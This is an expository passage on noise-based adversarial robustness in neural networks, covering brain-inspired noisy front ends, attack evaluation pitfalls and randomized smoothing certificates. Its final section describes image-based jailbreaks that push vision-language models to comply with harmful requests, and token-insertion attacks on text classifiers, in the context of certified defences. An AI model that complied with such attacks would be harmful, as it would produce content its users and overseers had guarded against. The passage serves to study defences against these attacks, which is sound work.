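The last term is hard to use because it can be negative and computing curvatures takes a lot of work. Bishop showed that it becomes negligible at the best fit when the noise is small. A flexible network with plenty of data learns to output the average of the right answers for each input, and small noise shifts that output only by an amount proportional to *s*². The average of *y* − *t* for each input is therefore also proportional to *s*², though individual errors can still be large. This makes the last term proportional to *s*⁴, which is a hundredth of *s*² when *s* = 0.1.

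The remaining term penalises the network's squared slopes, so training with noise favours a smoother network. Bishop pointed out that, for small noise, an engineer can get the same result by adding this penalty directly and training without noise.

For a classifier that outputs a probability *p*, Bishop's penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) times the squared slopes of the log-odds. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. Noise that doesn't change a confident answer adds very little to the loss, so the penalty is weakest around the images the network classifies most confidently, and the slopes there can stay steep.

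### Why the worst direction gets little protection

The penalty adds up the squared slopes in every direction, with no extra emphasis on the direction an attacker would choose. For example, suppose two linear classifiers each take 10,000 pixels as input. The first gives one pixel a weight of 1 and ignores the rest. The second, the toy cat detector, gives every pixel a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. The squared weights add up to 1 for both, so training noise penalizes them equally. But an attacker who can change every pixel by up to 0.01 can move the first classifier's total by 0.01 and the second's by 1.

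If the limit applies to the overall size of the change, as in Guo and colleagues' experiments, the two classifiers are equally vulnerable and the penalty applies to the right quantity, but it is far too weak. Random changes move the cat detector's total only a hundredth as far as deliberate changes of the same size, so training with such noise simulates attacks that are a hundred times too weak. Making up the difference would take noise with a standard deviation of 1 on every pixel, which is the whole range from black to white and would make any picture unrecognizable.

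Small random noise on the input should therefore help with random corruption but do little against attacks. Brain-inspired designs add much larger noise, inside the network instead of on the image.

### A noisy model of V1

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues first scored 30 image-recognition networks on how well each predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1. Networks that predicted the neurons better also resisted weak attacks better, with a correlation of 0.85, or 0.73 without the three networks that had undergone adversarial training.

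They then built a model of V1, fixed its weights, and used it to replace the first layers of ordinary networks. The combination is called VOneNet. Its 512 types of unit respond to striped patches, with sizes, orientations and stripe widths drawn from published recordings of monkeys. Half of them behave like V1's simple cells, whose responses depend on exactly where the stripes fall, and half like its complex cells, whose responses do not. The last stage adds random noise whose variance equals the unit's activity, as in a neuron with a Fano factor of 1. Dapello and colleagues scaled the activity to match spike counts in a 25-millisecond window, in which a V1 neuron fires 0.324 spikes on average. At that level, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57, well above the signal itself. The noise stays on during both training and use.

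The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of versions of ResNet50. The attacks were white-box, meaning that the attacker knew the whole network, and the attack column averages results over six kinds and strengths of attack. I calculated the last row from the change in accuracy that Dapello and colleagues report from leaving out the noise.

| Version of ResNet50 | Clean images | Attacked images | Corrupted images |
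|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
| Trained on noisy and stylised images | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| V1 front end with noise | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |
| V1 front end without noise | 74.3% | 20.5% | 41.5% |

The second row fits the derivation. Adding noise to the training images, even noise designed to be as confusing as possible, helped a great deal with corruption but hardly at all with attacks. The V1 front end did nearly as well under attack as adversarial training and lost much less accuracy on clean images. Most of its resistance to attack came from the noise, since removing the noise lowered accuracy under attack by 30.6 percentage points, while removing any other component lowered it by at most 4.5. Removing the noise also slightly improved accuracy on clean and corrupted images, so in this network the noise helped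 only against attacks.

Dapello and colleagues also tested noise alone by adding the same noise after the first layers of an ordinary ResNet50, and got less than half of the total gain. When they switched the noise off after training, both for computing the attacks and for classifying images, more than half of the gain under attack remained. So the later layers had learned to rely on steadier features, and the gain did not come only from noise confusing the attacker.

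The attacks were very small. The strongest per-pixel attack changed each colour value by one of its 255 steps, a quarter of the change used in adversarial training. A network trained against the smaller change would probably have kept more of its clean accuracy, so the table's comparison may unfairly favour the noisy network. NeurIPS accepted the paper, but its meta-review noted that the reviewers had some concerns about the strength of the robustness tests.

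The noise also complicates the original correlation. The noisy and noise-free versions of the V1 front end predict real V1 neurons about equally well but differ enormously under attack, so the score for resembling V1 does not measure what the noise contributes.

### How noise hides a small change

In a follow-up, *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) examined the networks' internal activity. A noisy layer responds to one image with a cloud of possible activity patterns. If the cloud for an attacked image overlaps the cloud for the original, later layers often cannot distinguish the two images.

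Suppose an attack shifts a layer's activity by 0.2 standard deviations of the noise. The best possible detector would correctly identify whether a given pattern came from the clean or the attacked image 54% of the time. The attack can then change the probability of any particular answer by at most 8 percentage points, whatever the later layers compute. As with the monkey's IT sites, the noise gives much less protection if the attack can shift many units together. With the same shift in each of 100 units, and independent noise, the limit rises to 68 points.

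Dapello and colleagues measured the overlap between the noisy networks' responses to clean and altered images by training a simple classifier to tell them apart. The classifier did badly on small attacks and improved as the attacks grew, while the networks' accuracy fell. Adversarial training keeps the responses to slightly altered images close together as they pass through the layers. In the noisy networks, these responses spread out, but no further than the noise had already spread the responses to the clean image.

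More noise hides larger attacks, but it also makes the clouds for cats and dogs overlap. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as the noise increased, while accuracy under attack peaked at an intermediate noise level. This rise and fall resembles stochastic resonance and would qualify as such under McDonnell and Abbott's broad definition, although here the noise hides an unwanted signal instead of lifting a weak one over a threshold.

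Dapello and colleagues found the same pattern in hearing. They trained networks to identify one of 793 words in a two-second clip, adding noise to the output of a stage that imitates the inner ear. Accuracy under attack peaked at an intermediate noise level, where it came close to that of an adversarially trained network. Adding noise only during training helped, and keeping it on during testing helped more. These results come from small samples of 100 clips at a time. Successful attacks on speech are also often audible to people, so they are not quite equivalent to invisible changes to a picture.

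### A larger attack, and wavelets instead of monkeys

In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2023) tested the V1 front end against pixel changes of up to 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10. They attacked with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps in the most harmful direction while keeping the total change within the limit. Like Dapello and colleagues, they averaged ten gradients at each step to reduce the effect of the noise on the attack.

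They also built a comparison front end that uses no monkey data. It is a scattering transform, which filters the image with mathematically defined wavelets, short waves of several sizes and orientations. They added Gaussian noise of the same strength to every unit. All the networks in the table had only three trainable or partly fixed layers before the output, so their accuracy on clean images is low, where guessing would score 10%.

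| Front end | Noise | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 model | Spike-like | 58.7% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| V1 model | None | 64.4% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Wavelets | Gaussian, 0.2 | 46.1% | 24.8% | 39.9% |
| Wavelets | Gaussian, 0.1 | 56.3% | 20.7% | 39.8% |
| Wavelets | None | 76.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, adversarially trained | None | 58.1% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

Under PGD, the V1 model kept about 9% accuracy and the adversarially trained network about 31%. The best wavelet network reached about 25%, but its accuracy on clean images fell sharply. At the lower noise level, it nearly matched the adversarially trained network on clean images but was about 11 points behind under attack.

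AutoAttack, a bundle of attacks that researchers use as a stricter test, lowered the adversarially trained network's score from 31.5% to 26.2%. But the noisy networks gave far more correct answers under AutoAttack than under plain PGD, so AutoAttack missed adversarial examples that PGD had found. Its scores would put the wavelet network well ahead of the adversarially trained one, and that ranking cannot be trusted. The relevant score for each network is its lowest under any attack, and even that is only an upper limit on its true robust accuracy.

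Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, report results with a similar warning sign. They put a fixed filter modelled on the electrical connections between retinal cells in front of ordinary networks, and trained some of them on images with random black and white specks. A ResNet50 with the filter, trained on the speckled images, kept 83% accuracy under PGD but only 76% under a weaker single-step attack, though a stronger attack should do at least as much damage. They also found that the filter's advantage disappeared when gradients could pass through it, which they relate to the lack of feedback from the cortex to the retina. Gradient masking, in which an attack fails only because it follows misleading gradients, seems a likelier explanation.

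### How much does the biological detail matter?

Su and Kempe concluded that the exact properties of monkey neurons are not needed. Their wavelet front end shares V1's general design, filtering an image with local waves of different sizes and orientations, but it is not fitted to recordings and has no spike-like noise. The scattering transform also reduces the image to a grid of 8 by 8 positions, compared with 32 by 32 for the V1 model. Discarding fine detail might itself make attacks harder, but Su and Kempe did not test that.

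Su and Kempe also replaced the V1 model's spike-like noise with plain Gaussian noise, and its accuracy under PGD fell to almost zero. The plain noise was probably too weak to matter in the V1 model, so this result doesn't show that the V1 filters need biological noise. At their settings, the spike-like noise has a standard deviation of at least 0.76 in every unit, even a silent one, while the strongest plain noise they tried in the V1 model had a standard deviation of 0.35. That plain noise lowered the V1 model's clean accuracy only from 64.4% to 63.0%, whereas the same amount cut the wavelet network's from 76.4% to 36.0%.

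When Su and Kempe replaced the V1 filters with fixed random ones but kept the spike-like noise, accuracy under PGD was 0.07%. The noise therefore needs suitable filters to provide robustness, although those filters need not be derived from monkey data.

Biological detail has improved accuracy on corrupted images more reliably than noise has, and it works without noise. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira, 2023) compared two noise-free versions of VOneNet, one with filter properties drawn from recordings of monkeys and the other with properties drawn evenly from the same ranges. The version based on recordings did better on all 15 types of corruption, and the other was about 9% worse in relative terms. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira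 and Marques, 2024) placed a noise-free model of the retina and thalamus in front of the V1 model. The combined model was 18.5% more accurate than a standard network on corrupted images, in relative terms, and slightly less accurate on clean ones.

These results differ from what we would expect if noise makes brains robust. The V1-like filters help with fog and blur, which people handle well, while the noise helps with tiny deliberate changes to images, where the evidence that brains are especially robust is weaker.

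### Recordings as a training signal

Other researchers keep the network's design unchanged and train it to imitate neural recordings while it learns to recognise objects. Li, Brendel and others (2019) trained a network to respond more like mouse V1, and Kong and colleagues cite this as evidence that imitation improves robustness. Safarani and others (2021) improved a network's accuracy on corrupted images by training it to predict macaque V1 responses as well as to classify images.

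The gains may depend little on what the neurons encode. Federer and others (2020) found that a network trained to imitate macaque V1 recognised objects better, but so did one trained to imitate random data with similar statistics. Pirlot and others (2022) also found that such random data gave gains comparable to those from neural data. The random data are targets for the network to match, not noise injected into it. But they seem to work as Bishop's noise does, by restricting what the network can learn, and any target with the right overall statistics imposes a similar restriction.

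Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell (2026), in *Monkey upload*, asked whether higher visual areas carry something more specific. They trained a small network on 100 categories of tiny photographs and aligned its layers with recordings from V1, V4 and IT, using three measures of similarity. They then tested it on 19 types of corruption. With VICReg, the most successful measure, the aligned network reliably beat the ordinary one on four of them (contrast, saturation, fog and frost).

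As a control, they shuffled the recordings so that each image was paired with the responses to a different one. With VICReg, correct pairing did better than shuffled pairing on nine of the 19 corruptions, so the content of the recordings made some difference. With a second measure, shuffling made no difference. With a third, shuffling hurt performance a lot, but that measure had given no reliable improvement with correct pairing when all three areas were used. The network was only about 45% accurate on clean images, so the gains might not carry over to a better one.

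### Choosing the shape of the noise

All the noise so far has been independent from unit to unit. Real neurons vary together, and the noise covariance is the matrix that says how strongly noise varies in each direction of a population's activity and which units vary together. In the linear model, noise with a variance of *v*₁ along one direction and *v*₂ along another adds a penalty of

*v*₁*w*₁² + *v*₂*w*₂²

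Suppose a learner has seen three bright cats and three dark dogs, and can tell them apart by either brightness or ear shape. If the noise has variance 2 along each feature, it penalizes using either one equally. If the variance is 4 along brightness and 0 along ear shape, the total is the same, but the noise penalizes only the use of brightness, so the learner will use ear shape.

*The Role of Neural Variability in Supporting Few-shot Generalization in Cortex* (Venkatesh, Shang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the cortex uses its variability in this way to learn from a few examples. Its mathematical model predicts that the best variability follows the natural variation within each category and is close to zero in the direction that separates two categories. The variability should also shrink as examples accumulate, since a learner with enough examples can learn from the data that brightness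 is irrelevant.

They found signs of all three in recordings from mouse visual cortex. Variability was aligned with the variation within categories. It shrank in a task-specific direction when the mice engaged with the task, and in every direction as stimuli became familiar. But engagement and familiarity change brain state in many ways, so the data are consistent with the theory but could have other explanations. Liu and colleagues' experiment also complicates the theory, because the monkeys' V4 neurons came to share more of their task-related variability as the monkeys learned. Both findings could be true if the total variability along the task direction falls while neurons share more of what is left.

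In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026), Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues tested shaped noise in a small network that sorts 28-by-28-pixel pictures of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset into ten types. Their method has four steps.

1. They trained the network normally.
2. They altered the training pictures, for example by attacking them, and recorded how much each unit in the second layer changed.
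3. They computed the covariance of those changes, which is largest in the directions that the alterations disturb most.
4. They froze the first two layers and retrained the rest on unaltered pictures, with random noise of that covariance in the second layer.

They compared this structured noise with independent noise of the same average variance. In the tests against most attacks, that variance was 2 per unit, which is large for a network whose layers pass on values between −1 and 1. Accuracy on clean pictures fell as the noise grew.

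Preble and colleagues report 55% accuracy with structured noise, 24% with independent noise and 0% with no noise under AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They give the attack strength as 0.166 of the range from black to white. However, their fuller results list 33% for structured noise and 4% for independent noise at a strength of 0.16, and 54% and 26% at 0.10, so the headline figures probably come from an attack of about 0.10. Structured noise gives the highest accuracy in all of these results, but two-thirds of the answers are still wrong at the higher strength.

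They don't mention averaging gradients over the noise, as Dapello and colleagues and Su and Kempe both did. A gradient computed from a single random draw points partly in a random direction, so these accuracies may well be too high, and by different amounts for different shapes of noise. The Square attack offers a partial check because it uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that do harm. At a strength of 0.16, structured noise kept 75% accuracy against it and independent noise kept 59%. Uncorrelated noise that varied in strength from unit to unit kept 71%, so the correlations added only 4 points here, compared with 25 under AutoPGD. Noise disturbs the Square attack too, because it evaluates each change using a random output.

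The advantage also depends on which layer receives the noise. When noise was added to the first layer, accuracy under AutoPGD at 0.10 was 50% with independent noise, 49% with structured noise, and 56% with uncorrelated noise that had a separate strength for each unit. The 56% is slightly better than the 54% for structured noise in the second layer. This may be partly because the second layer turns independent noise from the first into correlated noise, since several of its units share inputs. Consistent with this, a covariance measured from images with random pixel noise protected against attacks about as well as one measured from the attacks.

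Structured noise had its clearest successes on ordinary distortions. Under strong motion blur, networks with structured noise kept 64% accuracy, compared with 29% for independent noise and 30% for no noise. With rotated pictures, the figures were 63%, 30% and 28%. But the benefit seldom transferred to other distortions. Noise shaped by motion blur did little for rotation, for example, so the designer has to know the distortion in advance and have examples of it. The designer could then train on the distorted pictures instead, but Preble and colleagues do not report that comparison. They did compare structured noise with adversarial training. Under PGD attacks at a strength of 0.10, the adversarially trained network kept 74% accuracy and the network with structured noise kept 57%.

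## Randomized smoothing: a provable guarantee from averaging over noise

A noisy network's measured accuracy under attack is only an upper limit, because a better attack might lower it. Randomized smoothing can prove robustness instead. It runs an ordinary classifier on many copies of an input, each with different random noise, and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, no adversarial example can exist within a certain distance of the input.

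According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), the first such guarantee came from differential privacy, a theory of how noise can hide any one person's record in a dataset. The guarantee was correct but understated the method's robustness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the largest distance that can be guaranteed from the votes alone.

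### The theorem and why it holds

Take any classifier *f*, and let ε be Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*, drawn independently for every colour value in the image. The smoothed classifier is

*g*(*x*) = the most probable answer of *f*(*x* + ε)

Let *p*₁ be the probability of that answer and *p*₂ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that *g* gives the same answer for every image closer to *x* than

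*R* = (*s*/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)]

This distance is the certified radius. It is the square root of the summed squared changes, the same measure Guo and colleagues used for their attacks on monkey neurons. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. A standard bell-curve variable is below 1.28 in 90% of cases, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28.

Suppose *s* = 0.5, and the base classifier *f* answers "cat" on 90% of the noisy copies and "dog" on 10%. Then the radius is *R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. If *f* answers "cat" on 99% of the copies, the radius rises to 1.16, and if it answers "cat" on 60%, the radius falls to 0.13.

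To see why the theorem holds, we can picture the noisy copies as a round cloud centred on the image. An attacker who changes the image moves the whole cloud, and "cat" loses its majority once more than half of the cloud lies in "dog" territory. We know "dog" territory contains 10% of the original cloud, but not where it lies. In the worst case, it all lies in the direction the attacker moves, beyond a flat boundary. In that direction the cloud is a bell curve with standard deviation 0.5, so a boundary with 90% of the cloud behind it is 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64 from the centre. After a move of 0.64, the centre is on the boundary and the vote is tied.

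The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about hypothesis tests, implies that the flat boundary is the worst case. Among all regions that start with 10% of the cloud, the one that gains most from a shift contains the points whose probability rises by the largest factor. For a bell-shaped cloud, that factor depends only on how far a point lies along the direction of the shift, so the region is everything beyond a flat boundary. Since a classifier with this boundary would produce the same votes, nobody can prove a larger radius from the votes alone.

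Smoothing doesn't change the answers of a classifier whose boundary is flat, such as the toy cat detector. The detector's squared weights add up to 1, so the image that scored 0.5 lies exactly 0.5 from the boundary, and the certified radius is also 0.5. The attack that changed all 10,000 pixels by 0.01 has a total size of 1, so it still succeeds. Smoothing helps when the boundary is jagged, with thin pockets of wrong answers near the image, because the noise seldom hits those pockets.

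Randomized smoothing uses much more noise than the small pixel noise that does little against attacks when added in training, so the theorem does not contradict that finding. On a photograph with 150,528 colour values, noise with *s* = 0.5 has a total size of about 194, some 300 times the certified radius of 0.64. The noise has to be that large for its share in any single direction to match the attack. The base classifier must therefore recognise very noisy pictures, and Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with the same noise.

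### Counting the votes

Nobody can calculate *p*₁ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and pick the most common class.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Calculate a lower bound on *p*₁ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above 0.5, report the class and the radius *s* × Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

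The second step needs new copies because a class may have won the first vote partly by luck. The last step uses the simpler formula because it assumes the worst case, in which all the other votes went to one rival class.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 votes are for "cat", the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63, almost the ideal 0.64. With 90 of 100 votes, the bound drops to about 0.775 and the radius to 0.38.

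The number of votes also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, *p*₁ might be slightly below 1. A class with probability *p* wins every vote with probability *p*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which equals 0.001 when *p* is about 0.99993. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, the largest radius the procedure can certify is 3.8*s*. This limit applies even to a program that answers "cat" to every picture, whose answer no attacker can change. A radius of 4*s* would take about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5*s* about 24 million.

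Getting an answer without a radius takes much less computation. With 100 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image and was right 65% of the time. It abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who cannot change the answer may still be able to force an abstention by pushing the vote close to a tie.

### The average gives the guarantee

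The smoothed classifier in the theorem is deterministic. Each image has a fixed *p*₁, so an exact calculation would always return the same answer and the same radius for that image. Randomness enters only when a computer estimates *p*₁ from a sample, which weakens the result by adding the 0.1% chance of error. The toy detector needs no random numbers because a formula gives *p*₁.

Other researchers later derived the theorem from a property of averages. Let *h*(*x*) be the probability that a noisy copy of *x* is classified as "cat". Then Φ⁻¹(*h*(*x*)) changes by at most 1/*s* per unit of distance. With *s* = 0.5, moving the image by 0.1 lowers Φ⁻¹(*h*(*x*)) by at most 0.2, from 1.28 to 1.08, so a 90% share of "cat" votes stays at or above 86%. The noise distribution matters here only because it determines how much each nearby image counts in the average.

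The guarantee does not cover a single noisy run. In the example, a single run is wrong 10% of the time on the original image, and an attack of size 0.64 could make it wrong half the time.

Random sampling is still the practical way to compute the average for a deep network, for the same reason it helps with posteriors over many variables.

The guarantee also fails if the system discards some of the votes. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) studies systems that discard noisy copies on which the classifier is unsure. In one example, the input is a single number, the noise has *s* = 1, and the classifier answers "0" for negative numbers and "1" for positive ones. The system discards every noisy copy between −1 and 1. For an input of −0.1, 57.6% of the remaining votes are for "0", and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the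 majority changes when the input reaches 0, only 0.1 away.

The formula fails because moving the input also changes how many copies the system discards, so the remaining votes are no longer an average over fixed noise. Khilji and colleagues correct this by counting the discarded copies in the total. Then "0" has 18.4% of that total and "1" has 13.6%, which gives a radius of exactly 0.1.

### How smoothing differs from sampling a posterior

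Both methods draw random samples and count them, but a mouse that samples from a posterior averages over possible causes of what it sees, so the spread of its samples measures its uncertainty. Smoothing averages over noisy copies of the image, and the engineer chooses how much noise to add.

A sharp photograph of a cat might get 99% of the votes at noise level *s* = 0.25 and 60% at *s* = 1, although the evidence is the same. The share of votes is therefore not a confidence level, and smoothing gives no reason to expect it to be calibrated.

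The theorem also has limited relevance to brains. Trial-to-trial variability could smooth perception only if later areas pooled many responses with independent noise. A circuit might collect five effective samples in a fifth of a second, but a certificate at Cohen and colleagues' confidence level requires at least ten unanimous votes. Voting over five samples could still make perception steadier, but this would need experimental evidence.

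### The price in accuracy

The table gives results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a method classifies correctly with at least the stated radius. The figures in brackets are the accuracy of the same smoothed classifier on clean images.

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues (2019) | Carlini and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| 1 | 37% (57%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
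| 2 | 19% (57%) | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| 3 | 12% (44%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

Larger radii need more noise, which destroys more of the picture, so clean accuracy falls as the radius grows.

Most of the improvement between the two columns comes from removing the noise before classifying. The theorem assumes nothing about *f*, so *f* can be a denoiser followed by a classifier, an idea from *Denoised Smoothing* (2020). *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a publicly available diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Carlini and colleagues instead removed all the noise in one step. This was faster, and it was also more accurate because each small step adds new noise and loses information about the original image.

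Neither network was retrained. The classifier was 88.6% accurate without smoothing, so even the mildest smoothing in the table lowered its accuracy by almost six percentage points. At a radius of 3, networks trained specially for smoothing still did better.

These radii are small compared with the changes of size 30 that Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used to redirect people's answers.

A certificate is a lower bound on robustness, so the true robustness could be higher. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, report a persistent gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under actual attacks, and narrow it with tighter confidence bounds.

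### Changes limited per pixel

Many attacks limit the change to each colour value instead of the total size of the change. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) converts a certified radius to a limit per value by dividing it by the square root of the number of values. For a photograph with 150,528 values, the divisor is 388, so a radius of 0.64 guarantees only that changes of up to 0.0016 per value are harmless. That is less than half of one step on the 0-to-255 colour scale. Covering changes of eight steps, the usual limit for the tiny CIFAR-10 images, would require a radius of about 12 for the photograph.

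The toy detector shows that this loss can be real. Its radius of 0.5 becomes 0.005 per pixel, and an attacker can change the answer by shifting every pixel just over 0.005 in the right direction.

Changing the type of noise does not solve the problem. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proves that if a certificate uses only the vote shares, no choice of noise gives useful accuracy beyond a per-pixel limit that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of input values. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) finds a similar limit for a large class of noise distributions. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much noise a fixed per-pixel guarantee requires,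 and concludes that in images with enough pixels this noise overwhelms the content.

Higher resolution makes up for some of this. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images remain recognisable under more noise. If an image is made twice as wide and twice as high by repeating each pixel, averaging the four copies halves the noise. An engineer can then double *s*, which doubles the radius. But the square root of the number of values also doubles, so the guarantee per pixel stays the same.

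### A different noise level for each image

Some images stay recognisable under heavy noise and others don't, so a single noise level suits few of them. An engineer can't just pick the best level for each image, because an attacker's change to the image might also change the level chosen. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2026), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the guarantee still holds if the noise level is constant within the certified radius. They use one smoothed network to choose the noise level and a second to classify the image at that level. Each has its own certified radius, and the smaller of the two applies to the answer.

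The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet. Multiscale is an earlier method that also adapts the noise to the image.

| Radius | Fixed, *s* = 0.5 | Fixed, *s* = 1 | Multiscale | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.4% | 56.0% | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.5 | 64.4% | 47.8% | 55.8% | 60.6% |
| 1 | 52.4% | 37.4% | 41.0% | 48.0% |
| 1.5 | 34.8% | 29.4% | 30.8% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 24.0% | 25.2% | 17.0% |

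Sun and colleagues report that the dual method improves on Multiscale by 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which are relative gains equal to 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. A fixed noise level of 0.5 does better than the dual method at all three radii, even without the fine-tuning that the dual method's classifier received. But the fixed level of 0.5 certifies nothing at a radius of 2, because drawing 10,000 noisy copies per image caps its radius at about 3.2 × 0.5 = 1.6. The dual method therefore suits someone who wants reasonable results at every radius from one system, though at 2 it does worse than both Multiscale and a fixed level of 1.

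### Paying for fewer forward passes

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph with 100,000 forward passes, each a run of the network on one input. Sun and colleagues took 14 seconds to certify a tiny CIFAR-10 image with a diffusion denoiser and 10,000 passes, and 23 seconds with their dual method.

Approximating the average with a formula can reduce the number of passes through the network. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) run the network once and treat most of it as a straight-line function near the image. They then calculate how the noise would spread its outputs and sample from that much simpler distribution. On small devices such as a Raspberry Pi, this was up to 494 times as fast.

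However, the certificate is only as reliable as the approximation, which assumes that the noise is small. Smoothing noise on a photograph is very large in total, and drawing more samples from an approximate distribution does not correct the approximation. The calculation also includes uncertainty about the last layer's weights, estimated from the training data. That part resembles sampling from a posterior, unlike the noise on the image.

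Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use fewer passes through the network by weakening the guarantee. They run the full certificate on a few hundred typical unlabeled images, then use the results to set a threshold for a quick test of how confident the network is on a single noisy copy. The threshold is strict enough that, on average, at most 5% of future images will pass the test even though an attack can change the network's answer.

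They compared this with full smoothing on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14. The last row is *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), a noise-free alternative with up to two billion parameters. Its layers cannot amplify a change to the input, so its output changes by at most as much as the image does, and one pass is enough for a certificate.

| Method | Passes per image | Certified accuracy | What the guarantee covers |
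|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ResNet50 | 2,000 | 56.1% | Each image, with a small chance of error |
| Cheap test on the same network | 51 | 48.5% | The average over images |
| LipNeXt | 1 | 41.2% | Each image, with certainty |

The 51-pass test uses 50 passes to choose the answer. Its measured false-approval rate was 2.3%, well under the limit. But at a radius of 0.5, its certified accuracy was 28.0%, compared with 47.6% for full smoothing, and at 0.75 it certified no images. Running full smoothing only on the images that fail the 51-pass test takes 829 passes on average and certifies about as many images as running it on every image.

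Whether the full test is worth the extra computation depends on how much harm a wrong approval would do. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the test that needs less computation for jobs such as auditing large datasets, where a few errors are tolerable. Its guarantee limits only the average error rate, so it would hold even if every approval were wrong in a class that makes up 5% of the images. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot choose which images arrive, but an attacker who can will choose that class.

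The last row compares smoothing with LipNeXt, the best noise-free system. This comparison is needed to test whether noise is useful. Smoothing certifies more images, even with a much smaller network, so noise currently provides an advantage. It does so as a way of calculating an average, which takes thousands of passes and has a small chance of error.

### Language and vision-language models

Vision-language models take a picture and a written prompt and reply in text. Smoothing needs a vote among a few possible answers, but these models may word their replies differently each time. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) solve this in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* by having a second language model sort the replies into classes, such as harmful and harmless.

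They tested the method on an attack that adds a carefully altered picture to a harmful request to make the model comply. They kept the request fixed, added noise with *s* = 0.5 to the picture, and counted how many replies the second model judged harmless. The average certified radius with 100 noisy pictures was about half that with 10,000. Because graphics processors handle many pictures at once, the 100 replies took 2.8 seconds on four processors, compared with about 1.6 seconds for one reply. Some requests got no certificate because the model mostly complied with them.

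The guarantee covers one request combined with pictures within a certified radius of one original picture. Someone who uploads a picture can choose any picture and has no reason to stay within that radius. The guarantee is more relevant when an attacker can only slightly alter a picture from another source, such as a robot's camera.

The guarantee also depends on the second model. Seferis and colleagues correct for its mistakes, but they assume that it mistakes harmful replies for harmless ones as often as the reverse. If it instead accepts 30% of harmful replies as harmless and never makes the opposite mistake, the method can certify the wrong result. When only 40% of the replies are harmless, the second model will count 58% as harmless (the 40% plus 30% of the other 60%), and the method will certify that most replies are harmless when most are harmful.

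Text is harder to smooth because there is no obvious way to add a little Gaussian noise to a word. Some methods instead delete or replace words at random and take a vote. Their radius is a number of changed words or tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. Zargarbashi and colleagues smoothed a model that sorts news stories into four topics and certified it against inserted tokens. Certified accuracy was 91.0% with no insertions, 75.2% with two, 38.2% with four and 14.5% with five. An attacker who adds an ordinary sentence to a prompt will usually insert more than five tokens.

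The number of changed words is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. "Please cancel my order" and "I no longer want what I bought" mean nearly the same thing, but they are seven changes apart. Adding two words to the first request gives "Please do not cancel my order", which means the opposite. A radius of two would therefore leave the paraphrase unprotected and guarantee the same answer to two opposite requests. Protection against rewording would need noise that spreads a prompt over other ways of saying the same thing, and Seferis and colleagues describe designing suitable noisy prompts as an open problem.

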